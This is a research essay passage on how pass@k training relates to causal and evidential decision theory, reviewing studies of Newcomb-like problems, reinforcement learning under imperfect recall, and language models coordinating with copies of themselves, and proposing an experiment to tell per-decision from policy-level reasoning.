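For pass@k, the two belief rules agree if the number of attempts is fixed, because the model makes exactly k decisions whatever happens. In the date example, where the month comes first for 60% of users, both rules give answer A a 60% chance of being right. The rules can disagree if sampling stops after a success. Suppose a model always answers A and gets a second attempt only if the first fails. It then makes two attempts for each day-first user but one for each month-first user, so a thirder gives A only a 43% chance of being right during any given attempt. With a fixed k, the only remaining disagreement is about whether a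 change in one attempt comes with the same change in the others.

### What gradient training looks for

The main result of Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper is that the causal equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for maximizing expected payoff. These first-order conditions hold when no small shift of probability from one action to another would raise the expected payoff in proportion to its size. Gradient methods search for such points, so the result connects per-decision reasoning to training.

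A small increase in the probability of answer A applies to all k attempts. The chance that it changes two attempts at once is negligible, so the total effect is k times the effect of making the change in one attempt while the others stay fixed. The leave-one-out credit described earlier uses the same comparison. So although pass@k evaluates the whole policy, the training algorithm can improve it using only the credit assigned to individual decisions.

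Every ex ante optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but a causal equilibrium need not be ex ante optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns 5 only if it chooses L at one decision and R at a later one that looks the same. An agent that always chooses a third option, C, earns nothing and would still earn nothing if it changed only one decision, so always choosing C is a causal equilibrium. Choosing L or R with equal probability each time would earn 1.25 on average.

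Finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm is fast on every problem. Researchers therefore often settle for causal equilibria. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 61 problems to test how well this works. Some involve an agent that can't tell a test from real use, and others resemble the game Battleship with a player who forgets his misses.

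A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy solved only the small problems. In the paper's main comparison, the first-order methods reached the optimum wherever the solver established it. Regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far, matched the highest payoff of any method on about 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for ordinary gradient descent. But the researchers also constructed a problem where both kinds of first-order method stop at a policy that can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. First-order methods can therefore often find the policy that a policy-level planner would choose, but not on every problem.

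### Why pass@k results don't reveal the reasoning

If training can freely adjust the probability of each response, every causal equilibrium achieves the highest possible pass@k. On a single prompt, pass@k is an average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the situations the model can't tell apart, where p is the probability of a correct response in each situation. Each term is concave in p, meaning that equal increases in p bring smaller and smaller gains, and a concave objective has no lower peaks where training could get stuck. Every causal equilibrium also achieves the highest possible max@k, for the same reason.

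In the date example with two attempts, a policy-level reasoner answers A 60% of the time, the best mix for pass@2 found earlier. A per-decision reasoner prefers B if the other attempt answers A more than 60% of the time and A if the other attempt answers it less often, so the only equilibrium is also to answer A 60% of the time. Seeing this mix in a trained model therefore doesn't show which kind of reasoning the model uses, or whether it reasons about its attempts at all.

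Only policy-level reasoning gives a reason to randomize. At x = 0.6, pass@2 is 0.76 whether this attempt answers A or B, so a per-decision reasoner is indifferent. But if every attempt resolved that indifference by answering A, pass@2 would fall to 0.60. A policy-level reasoner can tell that the mix is better than any other rule the attempts could share.

A model can learn the mix without using either argument, because training settles where the updates toward A and B balance. The "meta-strategy" that Chow and colleagues attribute to their models could be a learned habit of this kind.

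### When both attempts must be right

The two kinds of reasoning can lead to different choices if success requires both attempts to be right, as in the pass^k measure for customer-service agents. In the date example, the chance of success is then

0.6x² + 0.4(1 − x)²

Always answering A succeeds 60% of the time, and always answering B succeeds 40% of the time. But always answering B is a per-decision equilibrium, because if the other attempt always answers B, switching only this one to A guarantees failure. A model that reasons about its whole policy compares the two rules and chooses to always answer A.

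Gradient training can get stuck in the same place, even though the objective scores the whole policy. The formula has its lowest value, 0.24, at x = 0.4, so training moves the model toward always answering A if it starts out answering A more than 40% of the time, and toward always answering B if it starts below 40%.

A majority vote among three attempts is a milder case. If all three answer B, changing one vote doesn't change the result, so always answering B is again a per-decision equilibrium. But a small shift toward A in all three attempts slightly raises the chance of success, so training could slowly move the model away from this equilibrium.

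When both attempts must be right, a policy-level reasoner would choose A, and so would a per-decision reasoner who expects the other attempt to answer A. This overlap is unavoidable when all the attempts share one payoff, because every ex ante optimal policy is then a per-decision equilibrium. The two reasoners behave differently only when they believe that the other attempts are following a worse policy.

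### What neural networks change

These results assume that training can set the probability of each response separately, which it can't do in a language model. A network's parameters affect many prompts at once, so training can stop at a compromise that is not an equilibrium for any single prompt. Pass@k is also no longer guaranteed to be concave in the parameters.

Training can also stall when the model is nearly certain, as in the earlier calculation with adjustable scores. In the date example with k = 2 and such scores, the gradient toward B is almost 70 times weaker at x = 0.999 than at x = 0.9, even though answering B more often would help more at x = 0.999. A model that almost always answers A can therefore stay far from any equilibrium for a long time.

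A response also consists of many token choices. Starting a solution with a convexity argument helps only if the model can finish the argument. If it can't yet, changing only the opening doesn't help, and changing the later steps has no effect as long as the model never uses that opening. Training can then miss a method that would raise pass@k, much as the agent that always chose C missed the payoff of 5.

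### What reward-trained agents learn

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case where the two kinds of reasoning lead to different choices. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but agents who take only the opaque box usually end up richer.

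In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest value. They prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and its policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is optimal given that it follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action it will randomly draw. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one, so these agents can't converge to always taking one box.

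Their results apply to repeated sampling. Suppose an agent plays a game in which both players have the same role, and its opponent follows the agent's own policy. The ratifiable policies are then exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing policy alone. In a game that pays 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing otherwise, the three ratifiable policies are to always choose a, to always choose b, and to choose a with probability 1/3. The task where both attempts must be right has the same structure, with ratifiable policies at x = 1, 0 and 0.4.

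Pass@2 resembles the game Death in Damascus, where an action becomes less valuable the more often the policy chooses it. A value-based agent that nearly always takes the highest-valued action can't settle in that game. It keeps switching because each action's value drops once the agent favors it. In a similar game, agents that chose more randomly and reduced the randomness slowly usually found the right mix of actions.

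Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which pass@k training uses, to future work. The behavior these methods encourage depends on how the trainer assigns reward. Suppose two copies of a model can each give up 1 point to give the other 3. If the trainer scores each copy on its own points, giving always lowers a copy's score by 1, so training discourages it. If the trainer scores both copies on their total, giving raises the score by 2, so training encourages it. Pass@k training also uses a shared reward, so it doesn't penalize a model for acting in the group's interest. But it doesn't require policy-level reasoning, because a model that reasons about each decision separately would also give if it wanted to maximize the total.

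*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) argues that an agent that repeats whatever earned high rewards in similar problems ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it would notice that taking one box tends to precede a larger payoff. The apparent conflict with Bell and colleagues comes from different assumptions about the predictor. The agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the box if the predictor foresees that choice, but if the predictor knows only the policy, the action drawn at random from the policy provides no further evidence.

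Independent attempts are like the second case, because once the policy is fixed, one attempt's answer gives no information about the others. Comparing samples within a batch therefore leads to per-decision learning. But a developer who compares whole models by their pass@k and keeps the best one is selecting among policies, even if none of those models reasons about its whole policy.

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer. The agent's behavior follows its own decision theory if the overseer scores the observed outcome, but follows the overseer's decision theory if the overseer sees only the action and estimates its value. By this argument, a verifier that runs unit tests would not impose a decision theory on the model, whereas a judge that grades how sensible each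 attempt is could pass its own on to the model. The paper assumes an agent that already has beliefs and a decision theory, and leaves open which decision theory describes existing reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### How models behave with copies of themselves

Some experiments directly test whether models take copies of themselves into account, though none described here used a model trained for pass@k. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each played one-round games with copies of themselves, without communicating. They were told only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 matched the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, and a score of 1 matched the best joint result.

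Most models did fairly well when copies had to make the same choice. When the copies had to make different choices, several open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. The researchers also tested the open models in teams of four to six players. Most did worse in these teams, and with three actions to choose from, nearly all scores were at or below the equilibrium level.

Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in the two-player games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the copies had to differ. Two independent copies with identical prompts could not score this high, because with two actions they differ at most half the time on average. The copies must therefore have used some difference in their prompts, perhaps the labels Player 1 and Player 2. Attempts in ordinary repeated sampling have no such labels, so they can differ only through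 randomness or some other internal difference. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share a policy.

The prisoner's dilemma is a better test of the reasoning, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the shift to cooperation had happened by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, then returned to defecting as similarity rose above that.

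When similarity was high, up to 96% of the models' reasoning traces contained the argument that similar players will make the same choice. This is the best evidence here that models can reason about a shared policy. But the behavior was not always well founded. Some models cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were random noise. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, which matters for a model that makes many attempts.

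Kundu and colleagues also propose a formula for the range between the two kinds of reasoning. It assumes that if one player changes its choice, each other player makes the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is per-decision reasoning, and at b = 1 the player chooses for all the copies at once. In the task where both attempts must be right, suppose a model currently always answers B. Switching to A would succeed with probability 0.6b instead of 0.4, so the model should switch if b is above 2/3.

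Models can also change their responses when a prompt mentions other attempts they can't see. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked three frontier models for slogans, stories and new uses for everyday objects. In one condition, each call also asked for a response that would stand out from others to the same task. This made the 150 responses in each set differ more in meaning without lowering their scores on automatic measures of quality. But a model can follow this instruction by avoiding its most obvious idea, without working out how its attempts should be distributed. If every copy avoids the same idea, they may all move to the next most obvious one. The researchers got better results by having the model list five broad directions and assigning an equal share of the calls to each.

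A model that worked out the right mix of answers might still be unable to produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model with instructions like "answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time." On each of five uneven targets, at least 98% of 200 calls gave the same answer. Swapping the percentages changed that answer from A to B, so the model was responding to the percentages but not randomizing. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a remedy: the model writes a random string, then uses it to choose an answer. The paper shows that this can come close to the target if the string is long enough and its characters are not too predictable. Pass@k training avoids the problem by adjusting the answer probabilities directly.

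### An experiment that could answer the question

A good experiment would train three versions of one model with the same number of samples and updates. The first would train for pass@1, and the second for pass@k without stating k in the prompt. The third would train for pass@k with k stated in the prompt and varied between 1 and 8. The usual training gives a model no way to know how many attempts count, so only the third version has a direct reason to learn to account for that number.

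The test would use new tasks, change the rule for success, and tell each attempt how the model had answered the same prompt before. The table shows what each kind of reasoning, and a fixed habit learned from pass@2 training, predicts in the date example. "Mix" means answering A 60% of the time, and the percentages are the chances of success.

| Task | Per-decision reasoning | Policy-level reasoning | Fixed habit |
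|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | A, 60% | A, 60% | Mix, 52% |
| One of two must be right, past answers were 95% A | B, 40% | Mix, 76% | Mix, 76% |
| Both must be right, past answers were 95% B | B, 40% | A, 60% | Mix, 28% |

In the second row, each per-decision reasoner answers B because it expects the other attempt to answer A. But both attempts receive the same message, so both answer B. A more careful per-decision reasoner could anticipate this and arrive at the mix, so the test can identify only per-decision reasoners that take the message at face value. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this weakness, as long as each copy cares only about its own score.

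Each attempt should also receive its own random number, so that a model that can identify the right mix can also carry it out. Researchers could use the paired games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) to check whether a model has merely learned to vary its answers. The players choose from the same options in both games, but one rewards matching choices and the other rewards different ones. A model that varies its answers out of habit would do well only in the second.

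The researchers could test transfer to abstract questions with DTBench, a test of reasoning about Newcomb-like problems from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, according to the research group Epoch AI. Using both parts would help distinguish changes in the model's views from changes in its ability to understand the problems.

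The pass@1 version is an essential control because models may favor evidential reasoning more as they become more capable. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* cites a December 2024 study by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Kundu and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. If the pass@k versions changed no more than the pass@1 version, any change would probably come from reinforcement learning in general. If only the version with k in its prompts passed the new tests, the likely cause would be practice at using k, since optimizing pass@k alone would not have been enough.
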